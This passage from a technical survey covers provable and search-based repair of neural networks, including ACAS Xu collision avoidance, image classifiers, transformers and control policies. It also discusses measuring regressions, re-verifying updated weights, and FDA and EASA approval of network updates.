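PRDNN can repair much larger networks than the search with a verifier can. Sotoudeh and Thakur applied it to SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 parameters, which they had cut down to nine classes. Its accuracy was 93.6% on ordinary photographs but only 18.6% on 752 photographs from a collection that such networks often misclassify. PRDNN tried to repair the network by changing one layer at a time, for ten different layers. For seven of them, it found a change that made the network classify all 752 photographs correctly. It proved that no such change existed for two others and ran out of time on the last. The best repair took eight and a half minutes and lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.3 percentage points. Sotoudeh and Thakur chose the best layer by measuring that loss,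 so an engineer without a suitable test set could easily choose a worse one.

They also repaired a digit classifier for fog. Each region was a line from a clean image to a foggy version of it, so the guarantee covered every strength of fog in between. After a repair of 100 such lines, accuracy on a set of 10,000 foggy images rose from 19.5% to 65.5%, while accuracy on clean images fell by 5.9 points. Changing an earlier layer instead raised foggy accuracy to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy by only 2.4 points. The improvement on other foggy images is good evidence that the repair generalises, but the guarantee covers only the repaired lines. Each line contains one pattern of fog over one image, so it does not include the same digit shifted by one pixel.

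The tool has to find every flat piece in a region, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the region's dimensions. Sotoudeh and Thakur could do this for lines in large networks and for two-dimensional slices in medium-sized networks, but not for the five-dimensional input sets of the ACAS Xu properties.

APRNN (2023), a successor to PRDNN, keeps the network's original architecture. Its repairs can move creases, so the linear program needs extra conditions that keep each ReLU in the same state at all the corners of a region. Each ReLU then stays in that state throughout the region, so the network is linear there. The repaired network has no jumps, but the extra conditions may exclude some repairs that PRDNN's two separate copies of the network would allow.

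### Patches for single linear regions

Changing a weight can affect inputs far from the error. Fu and Li therefore leave all the weights alone. Their tool, REASSURE, adds a small patch network whose output is zero almost everywhere except near the error. It works in four steps:

1. Find the linear region that contains the faulty input, meaning all the inputs for which the same ReLUs are on.
2. Use a linear program to find a linear correction p(x) that makes the property true throughout the region and whose largest value is as small as possible.
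3. Build a function g(x) out of ReLUs that equals 1 inside the region and drops steeply to 0 just outside it.
4. Add the following patch to the network's output, where K is at least as large as p ever gets:

h(x) = ReLU(p(x) + K g(x) − K) − ReLU(−p(x) + K g(x) − K).

Inside the region, g is 1, so the K terms cancel and h equals p. Where g is 0, both ReLUs output 0, so h is 0.

In the small network, y = x between 0 and 0.5, so the correction p(x) = −0.2x lowers the highest output there from 0.5 to 0.4. If g drops to 0 within a distance of 0.01, the output at x = 0.51 is still 0.49, which violates the property. That input belongs to the next linear region, which needs its own patch. When two faulty regions touch, the tool keeps both corrections from applying at the border by applying the first correction to both regions and then adding the difference between the two corrections in the second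 region.

Fu and Li proved more about the rest of the network than was proved for the other weight-changing methods. Every faulty region has a patch. Linear regions that do not touch the repaired one keep exactly the same outputs, and a neighbouring region that satisfied the property still satisfies it. Both results require g to drop steeply enough, and Fu and Li left calculating the required steepness to future work. A very steep drop also makes the output sensitive to tiny input changes at the region's edge.

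However, such a local repair barely generalises. Fu and Li repaired a digit classifier on 100 of the test images it had got wrong, and its test accuracy rose from 98.0% to 99.0%. The test set has 10,000 images, so the 100 repaired images account for the whole gain, and the patches made no net improvement on the rest.

Patches can also add too many parameters to a network. In one HCAS network, Fu and Li found 87 linear regions that violated a requirement to turn strongly right when an intruder approaches from the left. They repaired all 87 in 2.5 seconds. They also checked 79 regions that had satisfied the mirror-image requirement, and all 79 still satisfied it after the repair. But an average patch had 66 parameters, so the patches added about 5,700 parameters to a network that had about 3,000. A network for large images would need huge patches, because each patch has to describe its region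 in terms of every pixel.

For such networks, the patch can start from a hidden layer instead. In a version of AlexNet, an image classifier with about 60 million parameters, this reduced the average patch to 500,000 parameters, a thousandth of what a patch starting from the pixels would have needed. The repair is then local only in terms of the hidden layer's values, so two images that look different may receive the same correction. After 50 repairs, accuracy fell from 83.1% to 81.3%.

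### Retraining until a proof succeeds

The repair methods described so far do not use the training data. This helps when the data is private, but it discards information about how the network should behave on other inputs. *SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021) retrains the network, then uses a verifier to provide the guarantee.

Their program first searches for inputs with the lowest margin m(x), which is negative when an input violates the property. It keeps the worst violation it finds rather than the first, because this led to more successful repairs. It then resumes training with a penalty for each counterexample xᵢ:

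new loss = ordinary loss + sum of μᵢ × max(0, −m(xᵢ)).

Each penalty weight μᵢ starts at 1 and doubles whenever a round of training fails to fix its counterexample. When the search finds no more violations, the verifier tries to prove the property. If it finds another counterexample, training resumes.

The small network shows why the penalty weight has to grow. Suppose the ordinary loss is ten times the squared difference between the new output at x = 0.5 and the old output of 0.5. With a penalty weight of 1, the total loss is lowest at an output of 0.45, which still violates y ≤ 0.4. Doubling the weight moves the lowest point to 0.4, which removes the counterexample.

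A successful run proves that the property holds for its whole input set, in as many dimensions as the verifier can handle. But the method does not guarantee that the loop will end or that the changes will be small. When the original data is unavailable, the program can train on random inputs labelled by the unrepaired network, but this preserves that network's other errors along with its correct answers.

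Bauer-Marquart and colleagues also tried to make image classifiers robust within a radius of 0.03 around individual images. They succeeded in all 100 cases for a digit classifier, whose accuracy fell from 97.8% to a median of 96.0%. For a classifier of small colour photographs, they succeeded in 88 of 100 cases, and accuracy rose from 58.6% to a median of 69.6%. The extra training seems to have improved a weak network overall, so the rise is poor evidence that repair itself is harmless. Most of these repairs covered the area around only one image. When the team tried to repair the digit classifier around 25 images at once, three of four attempts succeeded.

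ProRepair (2025) computes a box of hidden-layer values for which the later layers are certain to give an acceptable output, then adjusts the network to bring the hidden values into that box. In the small network, y is at most 0.4 whenever the first hidden value is at most 0.4, so a repair could aim to bring the first hidden value into that range. Such a box is an easier target than a condition on the final output, but it can be stricter than necessary. For example, the original network is correct at x = 1 even though the first hidden value is 1 there, because the second neuron cancels it.

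### Reordering the outputs

A repair can also leave the faulty weights unchanged and correct the network's output scores. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (Leino, Fromherz and colleagues, 2021) adds a final layer that checks which properties apply to the current input and whether the scores satisfy them. If they don't, the layer rearranges the scores.

In one example, the scores for the five ACAS Xu advisories are 100, 900, 300, 140 and 500, and the highest score wins. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict", the first advisory, not have the worst score. Here it does, so the layer reorders the scores to 300, 900, 140, 100 and 500, which leaves the second advisory as the winner.

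The layer finds an acceptable order by treating each requirement that one score exceed another as an arrow between two advisories. The requirements are compatible if the arrows never form a loop. A property that contains "or" allows several sets of arrows, and the layer first tries those that keep the network's original choice of advisory.

The corrected network satisfies the properties on every input, whatever its weights, so it does not need to be checked with a verifier. Leino and colleagues also proved that the layer never changes a correct top prediction, provided that the properties allow it. If two properties contradict each other for some input, the layer returns no answer. Its running time does not depend on the size of the network, and in their experiments it added between 0.26 and 0.82 milliseconds to each run.

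The layer can enforce only properties about the order of the scores, which rules out property 1, a limit on the score itself. A program must also be able to tell from the input whether a property applies, which again rules out most properties about what a camera image shows. The correction also ends abruptly at the property's boundary. In the situation that property 3 describes, the layer forces a turn at 1,799 feet but leaves the network's advice unchanged at 1,801 feet.

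### What the repairs of ACAS Xu achieved

Four of the methods have published results on the 45 ACAS Xu networks.

| Method | Task | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberger and colleagues | property 8 on one network | three rounds of repair, no proof | stopped after several days |
| Sotoudeh and Thakur | ten flat slices of property 8, same network | all ten slices correct | 21 seconds |
| Bauer-Marquart and colleagues | 36 cases, 33 of them property 2 | 28 proved | median of 10 minutes |
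| Leino and colleagues | nine properties on 36 networks | all satisfied | 0.26 milliseconds added per run |

Property 8 is the most interesting target because the counterexample found in 2017 revealed a real conflict with the lookup table. Goldberger and colleagues ran their loop on it but stopped while the verifier was still checking the third repaired network. Their counterexamples were far apart, which suggests the error was not confined to one part of the input set.

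Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired ten randomly chosen two-dimensional slices that contained violations. Property 8 permits either "clear of conflict" or a weak left, but a linear program cannot express such a choice, so at each corner they required whichever of the two already had the better score. Changing the output layer worked, and the tool proved that changing any other single layer could not. The repair generalised well, correcting 5,176 of 5,466 other counterexamples, and the network remained correct on all 5,466 inputs in a second sample that it had handled correctly before. But the ten slices have no volume in the five-dimensional input set, and the 290 counterexamples that remained show that the network still violated property 8.

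The 28 proofs by Bauer-Marquart and colleagues cover entire five-dimensional input sets, and the repaired networks agreed with the originals on a median of 99.5% of random inputs. However, all 28 proofs concern property 2, which turned out to forbid acceptable behaviour. The program ran out of time on property 8 and on a combination of five properties that included it, and the verifier was inconclusive on property 7. The trial is good evidence that retraining can make a network satisfy a property it had violated, with little loss of accuracy, but there is no reason to think that the 28 repairs made the networks safer.

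Much the same applies to the output layer that Leino and colleagues added. They report 100% accuracy for the corrected networks, measured by agreement with the original networks on 5,000 random inputs per network. For property 2 this result is inevitable, because the layer only has to move "clear of conflict" out of last place, which it can always do without changing the top-ranked advisory. Unless another property also applies, the aircraft receives the same advisory as before.

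None of these repair sets would fix the closed-loop collisions that Bak and Tran found. The minimal modification problem requires a correct output F(x) for every faulty input. One of those collisions followed 75 seconds of advisories to turn right, so an engineer would first have to decide which of those advisories was wrong.

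## What repair does to the rest of the network

Provable repair guarantees correct outputs on the repair set, but almost every input a network receives in use lies outside that set. A repair can therefore satisfy its guarantee and still make the network worse overall.

### Why a local correction spreads

All of a network's outputs depend on the same weights, so a repair that corrects one output can change others. *Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a care robot that can reach its patient from everywhere except the kitchen. After a repair, it can also reach the patient from the kitchen, but it now drives dangerously in the patient's bedroom.

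The arithmetic is simplest in the output layer. Suppose a hidden neuron has the value h(x) for an input x, and an engineer raises the weight from that neuron to the output "cyclist" by δ. The cyclist score then rises by δ × h(x) for every input, not only for the one under repair. If the correct answer for some other input leads the cyclist score by m(x), it stays ahead only if

δ × h(x) < m(x).

For example, a network may miss a cyclist because the cyclist score is 0.5 too low in an image where h is 2. Raising the weight by slightly more than 0.25 corrects this. In an image of a pedestrian where h is 3, the same change adds about 0.75 to the cyclist score, so if "pedestrian" led by only 0.6, the network now gets that image wrong. Images where h is 0 keep their scores. A repair is therefore most likely to cause errors on inputs that strongly activate the altered neurons and on which the correct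 class had a narrow lead. The effects of changing earlier layers are harder to predict because those changes can also switch ReLUs on or off.

### Counting gains and losses

The repair rate is the share of known errors that a repair corrects. Researchers usually measure it on errors of the same kind held out from the repair, since a method could otherwise score well by memorising its repair set. Regressions are inputs that the network got right before the repair but gets wrong after it. Two common measures are the negative flip rate, which divides the number of regressions by the number of test inputs, and the break rate, which divides it by the number of inputs the network got right before the repair.

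A formula in *Repairing Deep Neural Networks Based on Behavior Imitation* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) connects these measures to accuracy. If a network is right on a share q of inputs, and a repair corrects a share u of its errors and breaks a share v of its right answers, the new share of right answers is

q(1 − v) + (1 − q)u.

The repair raises accuracy only if v, the fraction of previously correct outputs that it breaks, is less than u(1 − q)/q, where q is the network's accuracy before the repair and u is the fraction of its errors that the repair corrects. This limit falls as q rises. For a network with 99% accuracy and a repair that corrects half of its errors, the limit is about 0.5%.

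Two other measures capture damage that accuracy misses. The first, attack success rate, is how often an attacker's tiny change to an input turns a right answer into a wrong one, so a higher rate means less robustness. The second, fairness, compares the network's error rates across groups of people. If a network detects a disease in 90% of the men who have it but only 80% of the women, the gap in true positive rates is ten percentage points. A common fairness measure averages this gap with the gap in false alarm rates.

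### Methods without a formal guarantee

Most repair methods for large networks offer no proof. Some retrain the whole network on data chosen or created based on the failures. HUDD groups the failures by the network's internal behaviour, then retrains on images that resemble typical members of each group. DeepRepair generates new training images in the style of the failures. Apricot trains several copies of the network on different parts of the training data. For each image the original network gets wrong, it then moves the original's weights towards the weights of copies that get the image right and away from the weights of copies that get it wrong.

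Other methods first look for suspect weights. Arachne scores each weight on its influence on the output and its contribution to the errors, and selects the weights that no other weight beats on both scores. It then looks for better values by differential evolution, which starts with random candidates, combines them to make new ones, and keeps those that fix more failures and break fewer correct answers. CARE instead estimates each neuron's causal effect on the errors, then searches by particle swarm optimisation, which moves many candidates at once towards the best values found so far.

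NeuRecover also uses the network's training history to limit regressions. It compares saved versions of the network to find images that an earlier version classified correctly but the final one gets wrong, and images whose classification improved during training. It then changes only weights that affect the first group but not the second.

These methods work on larger networks than constraint solvers can handle, but their developers can understate side effects. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a search-based method for removing unfairness, vulnerability to attacks, and backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in the training data. The paper calls the method's typical loss of accuracy, under 2%, negligible. But a loss of two percentage points would triple the errors of a network that started at 99% accuracy.

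### Sixteen methods on five networks

Developers usually test their methods on different networks and data, so the results are hard to compare. Some also repair a network with part of the test set, or choose the best repaired version by its test results, and both practices make a repair look better than it is. You et al. therefore tested 16 methods in the same set-up. They kept the repair set separate from the test set, used a third set to choose among repaired versions, and ran each method three times with its recommended settings.

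| Images | Network | Layers | Accuracy before repair | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | LeNet5 | 8 | 97.90% | 5,000 |
| Faces (UTKFace) | FaceNet | 11 | 90.33% | 1,976 |
| Objects (CIFAR10) | VGG16 | 42 | 86.22% | 5,000 |
| Objects, partly in grey (CIFAR10S) | ResNet18 | 69 | 65.54% | 10,000 |
| Objects in 1,000 classes (ImageNet) | DenseNet121 | 249 | 71.70% | 25,000 |

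Methods that retrain or adjust the whole network fixed the most errors, but they also caused the most regressions.

| What the method changes | Methods | Errors fixed | Relative change in accuracy | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 6 | 14.82% | +0.17% | 1.94% |
| Layers or linear regions | 2 | 5.99% | −0.50% | 0.94% |
| Selected neurons | 8 | 7.32% | −1.01% | 1.72% |

These averages cover different sets of networks, because only eight of the 16 methods worked on all five. The other eight crashed, did not fit the architecture, or lowered accuracy by more than 10% on at least one network. In the 63 cases where a method ran, only 11 repairs fixed more than 5% of the errors without lowering accuracy, and ten of those used whole-network methods.

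Editable Training changes the training objective so that later corrections disturb the network less. On CIFAR10S it fixed 36.49% of the errors but broke 12.39% of all test images. That is about 1,260 images corrected and 1,240 broken, so accuracy barely changed even though a quarter of the images went from wrong to right or from right to wrong. GenMuNN, which searches by random mutation, caused almost no regressions, but it fixed nothing on four of the five networks.

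The best result came from Apricot on the digits. It fixed over 70% of the errors, or about 75 images, and broke about 20 others. Apricot took almost 14 hours to repair this tiny network because it had to train 20 copies. On CIFAR10S it fixed only 2.62% of the errors, and on ImageNet it lowered accuracy by more than 10%. Arachne ran on ImageNet but fixed only 0.34% of the errors.

You et al. conclude that current methods suit small networks better. This is plausible, but each network in the study had its own images, so the results can't separate the effect of network size from that of task difficulty. The study also leaves out the simplest alternative, continuing ordinary training with the repair images added. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much the more elaborate methods gain from their design and how much from the extra data.

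The effect on robustness varied between networks. Apricot cut the attack success rate on the digits by 70%, to 23%, but raised it by 7% on the faces. After a repair by INNER, a method that adjusts the features neurons respond to, attacks on the digit network succeeded 99.7% of the time. HUDD was among the best at raising accuracy but made networks less robust in every case, which a check of accuracy alone would have missed.

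Most methods had little effect on fairness. The worst result came from 3M-DNN, which widened the gap between racial groups on the face network by 44%. The absolute increase was small, from about 0.020 to 0.029 on a scale from 0 to 1. INNER reduced the same gap to 0.013.

No method was best at both fixing errors and preserving accuracy, robustness, fairness and the network's earlier correct answers. You et al. found that running the original and repaired networks together, for example by averaging their scores, reduced the side effects. This takes more computation, and it could undo a guaranteed repair because the original network's wrong scores would again affect the answer.

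### Whether the comparison is fair to provable repair

Two of the 16 methods, 3M-DNN and REASSURE, guarantee correct answers on their repair sets. 3M-DNN differs from the other methods in that it can change several layers, but You et al. ran it on only one part of each network because searching several parts took too much computation. This restriction probably made little difference to the results, since Refaeli and Katz found almost no benefit from changing two layers instead of one.

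The choice of measure matters more, because You et al. counted corrected errors in the test set, whereas the guarantees apply to the repair set, where a provable method should fix every error it accepts. REASSURE's patches are local, so they are unlikely to correct errors on images outside the repair set. REASSURE also ran on only two of the five networks, because it requires at least three consecutive fully connected layers.

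The comparison is still fair for a hospital or car maker that wants fewer mistakes on future images. A guarantee about old images doesn't provide that, and the two methods otherwise did little to reduce mistakes on new ones. But the study did not test repair of a written property over a whole region of inputs, as in collision avoidance, and it left out PRDNN, APRNN and SpecRepair. Its rankings are therefore little help in choosing a method for an ACAS Xu network.

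### Trying to avoid every regression

*An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (Nakagawa, Tokumoto et al., 2025) describes how engineers at Fujitsu tried to repair an image classifier without breaking any of its correct answers. The network sorted cars into seven classes and was trained and tested on 10,186 images that the company had collected with security uses in mind. The engineers wanted to improve its answers on partly hidden cars and, separately, on cars seen from the front or back. Nobody had saved the training history, so they used a simplified version of NeuRecover that works without it.

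Apart from terms that measure the training loss, the search gave each candidate repair the score

share of failures fixed + α × share of correct images preserved.

A larger α penalises regressions more heavily. The team ran each of 66 combinations of settings ten times. As they raised α, both regressions and repairs fell. When they required no regressions on either the training or the test images, the repair fixed very few images, sometimes one or none. Some settings left the weights almost unchanged.

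Nakagawa and colleagues saw more regressions when they doubled the number of correct images checked during the search. They attribute this to the smaller penalty for breaking each image. With α = 6 and 500 correct images, breaking one lowers the score by 6/500, or 0.012 points. With 1,000 images, it lowers the score by only 0.006. If there are 50 failures to fix, each fix adds 0.02 points, so with 1,000 images the search can break three images to fix one and still improve its score. A developer who enlarges the set of correct images should therefore raise α in proportion.

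The difficulty also depended on which images the repair targeted. The team repaired the network for front and back views without regressions, although the gain in accuracy was small. For partly hidden cars, they preserved overall accuracy, but some previously correct answers became wrong. They suggest that these images were harder because the hidden area can vary so much in size and position.

### Repairing transformers

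The networks in these comparisons have older designs than transformers, the basis of current language models and many image classifiers. Transformers alternate attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the input, with ordinary feed-forward layers. *REPTRAN* (Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) presents RepTran, a search-based repair method for transformers. It looks for suspect weights in the last feed-forward block, favouring neurons that are strongly active on failures and whose activity varies differently on failures than on correct inputs. It then searches for new values for those weights, as Arachne does.

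The tests covered 18 kinds of error in two image classifiers, such as often mistaking one class for another. RepTran fixed an average of 74.7% of the targeted errors in new images and broke 1.5% of the correct answers. Arachne fixed 17.1% and broke 0.2%. But RepTran changed 472 weights and Arachne only 11 on average. When a modified Arachne could change as many weights as RepTran, its repair rate was significantly lower than RepTran's in only one of eight comparisons. Most of RepTran's advantage therefore seems to come from changing more weights.

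Ishimoto and colleagues consider the trade-off reasonable because the break rate never exceeds 5.7%, while the repair rate reaches 95.2%. But the repair rate is a percentage of the targeted errors, and the break rate is a percentage of the correct answers, which are far more numerous. In the case with the 95.2% repair rate, the test set contained 21 targeted errors and 9,118 correct answers. RepTran fixed 20 of those errors and broke about 80 correct answers. In the case with the highest break rate, it fixed about 12 targeted errors and broke about 490 correct answers. In all 18 cases, it broke at least about four correct answers for each targeted error it fixed. These figures do not give the change in accuracy, because RepTran may also have corrected errors outside the target group, which the researchers did not count. They do show that such a repair makes sense only if the targeted errors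 are much more serious than the new ones.

The study also includes PRoViT, a provable repair method for image transformers. It corrects every image in the repair set by solving a linear program, by further training, or by a short round of training followed by a linear program. The table compares each version with RepTran when all of them change the same block.

| PRoViT version | Repair rate | Break rate | Time |
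|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program | +1% | +22% | +90% |
| Further training | +10% | +20% | −84% |
| Short training, then linear program | +5% | −20% | +51% |

Ishimoto and colleagues stress that no version beats RepTran on all three measures. For a safety-critical network, though, the last version looks better because it fixed slightly more, broke less, and gave a guarantee. The 51% increase in running time matters little, since RepTran took only about eight minutes on average. Scale was a more serious problem for the linear program alone, which failed to finish within half an hour in five of nine cases on the classifier with 200 classes.

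One result seems to count against PRoViT. For each group of errors, the combined version broke between 48 and 199 images in all five runs that no other method broke every time, even though its average break rate was lower. This discrepancy may arise because RepTran's random search breaks different images in each run, and the count includes only images that fail in every run.

### Repairing control policies

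When a network steers a vehicle, changing one output can send the vehicle on a different route, so regressions are harder to contain. Lu and colleagues divide the possible starting states into regions and use a verifier to prove from which regions the vehicle always completes its task. To prevent regressions, they require the repair to keep all those proofs valid while correcting as many other regions as possible.

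Their program, ISAR, repairs one region at a time by simulated annealing, which makes random changes to the weights and sometimes accepts a worse result to avoid getting stuck. Each simulated run receives a score r, which is positive if the run meets its requirement and larger if it does so with more room to spare. The program tries to maximise

average r in the faulty region + λ × average log r in the protected regions.

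The logarithm acts as a barrier. It falls from −2.3 at r = 0.1 to −6.9 at r = 0.001, so the penalty rises steeply as a safe run approaches failure. After the search, the verifier checks the new network.

ISAR preserved every verified region in both of its test problems, and none of the methods Lu and colleagues compared it with did. ISAR repaired 81.4% of the faulty regions for an underwater vehicle and 23.5% for a simulated car that must climb a hill. The preserved regions are formally verified, but a region counts as repaired if runs from a sample of its starting states succeed. The repair may also break a safe region if the verifier cannot prove that the region is safe.

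Repair can improve a network's performance as well as its safety. In *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models* (2024), Majd, Clark and colleagues trained a robot to move through a simulated hospital by copying a person's driving. They then adjusted its network using a second network that predicts collisions. After the repair, the robot reached its goal on 98.1% of trips, up from 68.7%, and kept a safe distance from obstacles 97.8% of the time, up from 74.4%. Both could improve because a robot that hits something also fails to reach its goal. The gain depended on the second network's accuracy. When that was below 96%, the robot reached its goal on fewer than 90% of trips.

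The same method had a clearer side effect in a powered lower-leg prosthesis. Majd and colleagues limited the pressure on the heel and the speed of the ankle, and the repair corrected at least 99% of the unsafe cases in new data. In situations that were already safe, the error in the predicted ankle angles rose by 2% to 30%, with the largest increase when the network had no pressure readings. The trial involved one healthy person, so it doesn't show whether someone who depends on a prosthesis would notice the added error or stumble because of it.

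### When a guarantee is worth a loss elsewhere

Counting errors treats them all as equally serious, which they seldom are in safety-critical systems. Suppose a repair removes errors that occur with frequency f and cause harm H each, and adds errors with frequency g and harm G. It reduces the total harm if

f × H > g × G.

In collision avoidance, this can justify many regressions. If a dangerous encounter occurs once in 100,000 and a missed turn there is 1,000 times as harmful as a needless turn elsewhere, the repair is worthwhile if it adds less than one needless turn per 100 encounters. The guarantee is valuable because the region is defined by distances and speeds, and future encounters will fall inside it.

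A guarantee on a few photographs is much less useful, because a car will never record exactly the same image again and a hospital will not diagnose the same X-ray twice. Such a repair helps only if it also corrects similar images, and engineers have to test whether it does. Unless those tests show a benefit, engineers have little reason to accept any loss of accuracy for the guarantee.

Counting regressions is also not enough to estimate g × G, because their harm depends on where they occur. A developer should examine the inputs that the repaired network newly gets wrong and rerun the verifier on every property the old network satisfied. Rerunning the verifier is now quick for ACAS Xu, but for a medical network without such properties, specialists would have to review the changed diagnoses.

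New errors can also do more harm than old ones of the same kind. You et al. point out that doctors get used to a diagnostic network and may be unfamiliar with the mistakes of an updated version. If they have learned to double-check its readings of one kind of scan, a repair that moves the errors to another kind could lead to more missed diagnoses, even if the network makes fewer errors in total.

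## Correcting a network that is already in service

A repair produces a new file of weights, but aircraft, cars and hospitals keep running the old file until someone replaces it. The developer must first test and verify the new network, get any approval the law requires, and deliver the same version to every user. Sometimes it is quicker or safer to leave the network unchanged and limit the harm its errors can do.

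### From new weights to a new release

Developers often change a network once more after training or repair, by rounding its weights to 16-bit or 8-bit numbers so that it runs faster. This step, called quantisation, can undo a narrow repair. If the score for "cyclist" now leads by only 0.01, rounding may put it behind again. A sensible order of work is therefore:

1. Round the weights, prepare the network for its hardware and freeze that version.
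2. Run the old test set, the errors that users have reported and new examples of similar situations. Examine every input on which the old and new networks disagree.
3. Verify every property again, including those that seem unrelated to the error.
4. Repeat the closed-loop analysis and the simulator runs.
5. Apply for approval if the change needs it.
6. Distribute the update, record which version each user is running, and keep the old one in case the new one turns out worse.

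The third step takes minutes for the ACAS Xu networks, but the fourth can take much longer. Akinwande and colleagues' greyscale analysis of a braking car took 43 days, and a developer would have to repeat it for every new set of weights.

### Why an old proof does not cover new weights

A verifier calculates its bounds from the network's weights, so a proof holds only for the weights the verifier checked. The small network y = a ReLU(x) + b ReLU(x − 0.5) satisfied the property y ≥ 0 with a = 1 and b = −2. Lowering a to 0.8 corrected the peak but made the property false.

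A developer can allow for small changes in advance. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) describes a method that replaces each weight with a range and proves the property for every network whose weights lie within the ranges. Later updates that stay within these ranges need no new proof. For example, if a may lie between 0.8 and 1.2 and b between −2.4 and −1.6, the output is at most 0.6 at x = 0.5 and lies between −0.4 and 0.4 at x = 1. The property y ≤ 0.6 holds for all these networks, but y ≥ 0 fails for some. Wider ranges allow larger updates but loosen the verifier's bounds, and some repairs, such as Goldberger and colleagues' change of about 35 to a single weight, are far too large for any useful range.

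If only the output layer changes, the room for change follows from how comfortably the old proof succeeded. Let s be the smallest lower bound on the margin between two scores in the old proof, η the greatest length of the list of values entering the output layer, and δ the size of the change to that layer's weights. The margin can then change by at most √2 × η × δ, so the old proof still works if

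δ ≤ s / (√2 × η).

With s = 0.2 and η = 4, the change can be up to about 0.035. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) prove a general version of this bound in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*. It suits minimal repairs of the output layer if they are small enough.

For other changes, Ugare and colleagues reuse the old proof's case splits but not its bounds. Branch and bound spends much of its time on cases that are too large and need splitting again. Their tool, IVAN, records the splits in a tree and starts on the new network from the final cases. On the small network, the proof of y ≤ 0.6 split the inputs at x = 0. After a repair to a = 0.8 and b = −1.6, a verifier checking y ≤ 0.4 from scratch gets an upper bound of 0.6 for the whole range, which is inconclusive, so it has to split. If it starts from the old split, it can prove both halves immediately. Because IVAN calculates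 new bounds with the new weights, the result is as sound as that of a fresh run.

Starting from the final cases almost halves the number of bounds to calculate. IVAN reduces the work further by removing splits that did little to improve the old bounds and by favouring neurons whose splits worked well. In the best result, IVAN reduced a tree of 345 cases to 28, of which only 14 needed new bounds, and the time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. For image classifiers, the table shows how many times faster IVAN was than a fresh run. A figure below 1 means IVAN was slower.

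| Classifier | 16-bit rounding | 8-bit rounding | Random change of 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Digits, convolutional | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Photographs, convolutional | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| Photographs, wide | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| Photographs, deep | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

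For ACAS Xu networks, the speed-up was 9.5 times after 16-bit rounding and 3.1 times after 8-bit rounding. The speed-up shrinks as the weights change more, because the old splits no longer suit the new network. Ugare and colleagues tested rounded and randomly altered networks, not repaired ones, and a repair may concentrate its changes in the neurons that matter for the property. IVAN also requires the old and new networks to have the same ReLUs, so it can't be used with REASSURE, which adds patches, or PRDNN, which makes a second copy of the network.

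Another approach is to reuse work between queries about the new network. A proof template is a set of hidden values from which a verifier has already proved that the output will be acceptable. If another query leads only to values in that set, the verifier can stop there. For one digit classifier, *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) reports speed-ups of 1.28 times with an existing way of choosing templates and 1.41 times with a new one, but also that careless reuse can slow verification. The method in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* instead stores combinations of ReLU states that a search has ruled out. These conflicts depend on the weights, so they too would need checking after a repair. Ugare and colleagues also describe ReluDiff, which bounds the difference between two networks' outputs. If no score changes by more than d,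 the margin between two scores changes by at most 2d, so any old proof of a margin larger than 2d still holds.

These savings matter little when a fresh proof takes seconds. They could matter for queries that take hours, but a twofold or threefold speed-up will not make a proof feasible if it was far from feasible before the repair.

### Approval in medicine

A significant change to a medical device can require a new application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A predetermined change control plan lets a maker get future changes authorised in advance. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should describe

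- the modifications that the maker intends to make,
- the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and
- the effects that they may have on the device's safety and effectiveness.

The FDA reviews the plan along with the device application, and the maker can then make each listed change without applying again. The guidance covers all the main routes to market. It replaces a final version from December 2024, which also set out which types of change suit a plan, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024).

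A change must be specific enough to test and must keep the device within its intended use. For example, a plan for a network that detects pneumonia could allow retraining on X-rays from additional hospitals if accuracy does not fall at any hospital in a fixed test set. It could not allow retraining the network to detect lung cancer. According to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), the guidance also explains when a modification still needs a new submission.

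A plan helps only with the kinds of repair the maker foresaw. Retraining on missed cases is easy to foresee, but attaching a patch network to correct an unexpected fault is not. Even with a plan, the maker must still report any correction made to reduce a risk to health. The plan's main advantage is speed, since a hospital might otherwise keep using a network with a known fault while its replacement awaits review. But the plan's tests were chosen before anyone knew about the fault, so they may miss damage caused by the repair.

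### Approval in aviation

European rules for machine learning in aircraft were still unfinished in late 2026. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) find in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that existing aviation standards are inadequate for systems developed from data. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes to address this with learning assurance, which means evidence about how developers chose the data, trained the network and checked the result.

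In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) includes robustness tests, in-service monitoring and configuration control in this evidence. Configuration control means tracking which version of a network each piece of evidence concerns, so it is essential after a repair. The first issue of EASA's concept paper also lists verification of the inference model, the version that runs on the aircraft, as a separate step.

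EASA has since expanded its guidance. Issue 02, published in 2024, covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. A proposed Issue 03, which was open for comment until 12 August 2026, adds systems that may act with no human present. The formal rules are less advanced. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the agency had yet to publish its responses to comments. That proposal covers only assistance and cooperation, so it would probably not be enough for a drone that avoids collisions by itself. A second proposal is meant to adapt the rules to particular areas of aviation.

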